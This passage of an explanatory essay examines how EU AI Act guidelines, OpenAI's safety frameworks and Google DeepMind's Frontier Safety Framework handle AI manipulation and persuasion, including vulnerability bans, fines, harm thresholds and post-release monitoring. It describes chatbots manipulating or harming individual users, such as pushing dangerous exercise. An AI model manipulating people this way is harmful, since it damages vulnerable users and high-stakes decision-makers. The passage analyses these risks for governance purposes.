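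A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The guidelines exclude people who are vulnerable for any other reason. A child or someone with a long-term mental illness could qualify, but loneliness, grief and overwork are not listed. A finance officer who is not vulnerable would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation, and Lachman's nurse might have to as well.

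The wording doesn't settle whether a very rare harm counts as "reasonably likely" when a chatbot has so many users that it will almost certainly harm somebody. The guidelines' examples suggest that harm to a minority can be enough, since they would ban a well-being chatbot that pushes people into dangerous exercise if "certain users" can be expected to follow its advice. But the guidelines also excuse companies from harm caused by outside factors they couldn't reasonably foresee, such as a crisis in the user's private life. A company facing a claim like those in the current lawsuits would probably argue that such factors caused the harm.

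A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, but someone has to notice small-scale harm first. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), so the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

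### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat persuasion

Developers could notice small-scale harm before any regulator does, because they can test their models before release and monitor conversations afterwards. But their published safety frameworks focus on very large harms.

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe dangers from its models, listed persuasion as one of the main risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion needed solutions at the level of society and did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi quoted this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found it unconvincing.

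Other reactions were mixed. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the company's terms of service could reasonably deal with the problem, and said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. The DeepMind experiments support his point about evaluation, since their results varied by topic and country.

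OpenAI addresses persuasion again in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The EU's Code of Practice, which the framework is meant to satisfy, also mentions the targeting of high-stakes decision-makers, but OpenAI's examples don't include it.

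OpenAI defines systemic risk to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Arup's loss was about one-fortieth of that dollar threshold. Many private tragedies might not qualify either, even if their combined toll passed the thresholds, because each could count as a separate incident. The definition is not exhaustive, so OpenAI could still choose to treat them as a systemic risk.

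OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is sensible for a harm that depends on who the user is, provided OpenAI looks for individual victims as well as campaigns. A single harmful conversation doesn't leave the pattern of similar messages across many accounts that a campaign does. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after trouble with cybersecurity tests.

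Google DeepMind has gone somewhat further by introducing a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which it kept in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, making severe harm more likely. The definition allows for long conversations and depends on expected harm, so read literally, it could cover a model that influenced one very powerful person.

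Elsewhere, though, the framework describes the risk as misuse that could lead to "large scale harm", and it too calls this part exploratory. The newsletter frontierrisk criticizes the company in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for relying on its own judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that small-scale and private deployments may pose "substantially less risk" than large or public ones. This is correct when the users are chosen at random, but it is a poor guide when they are patients in a crisis clinic, a bank's finance staff or the advisers to a head of government.
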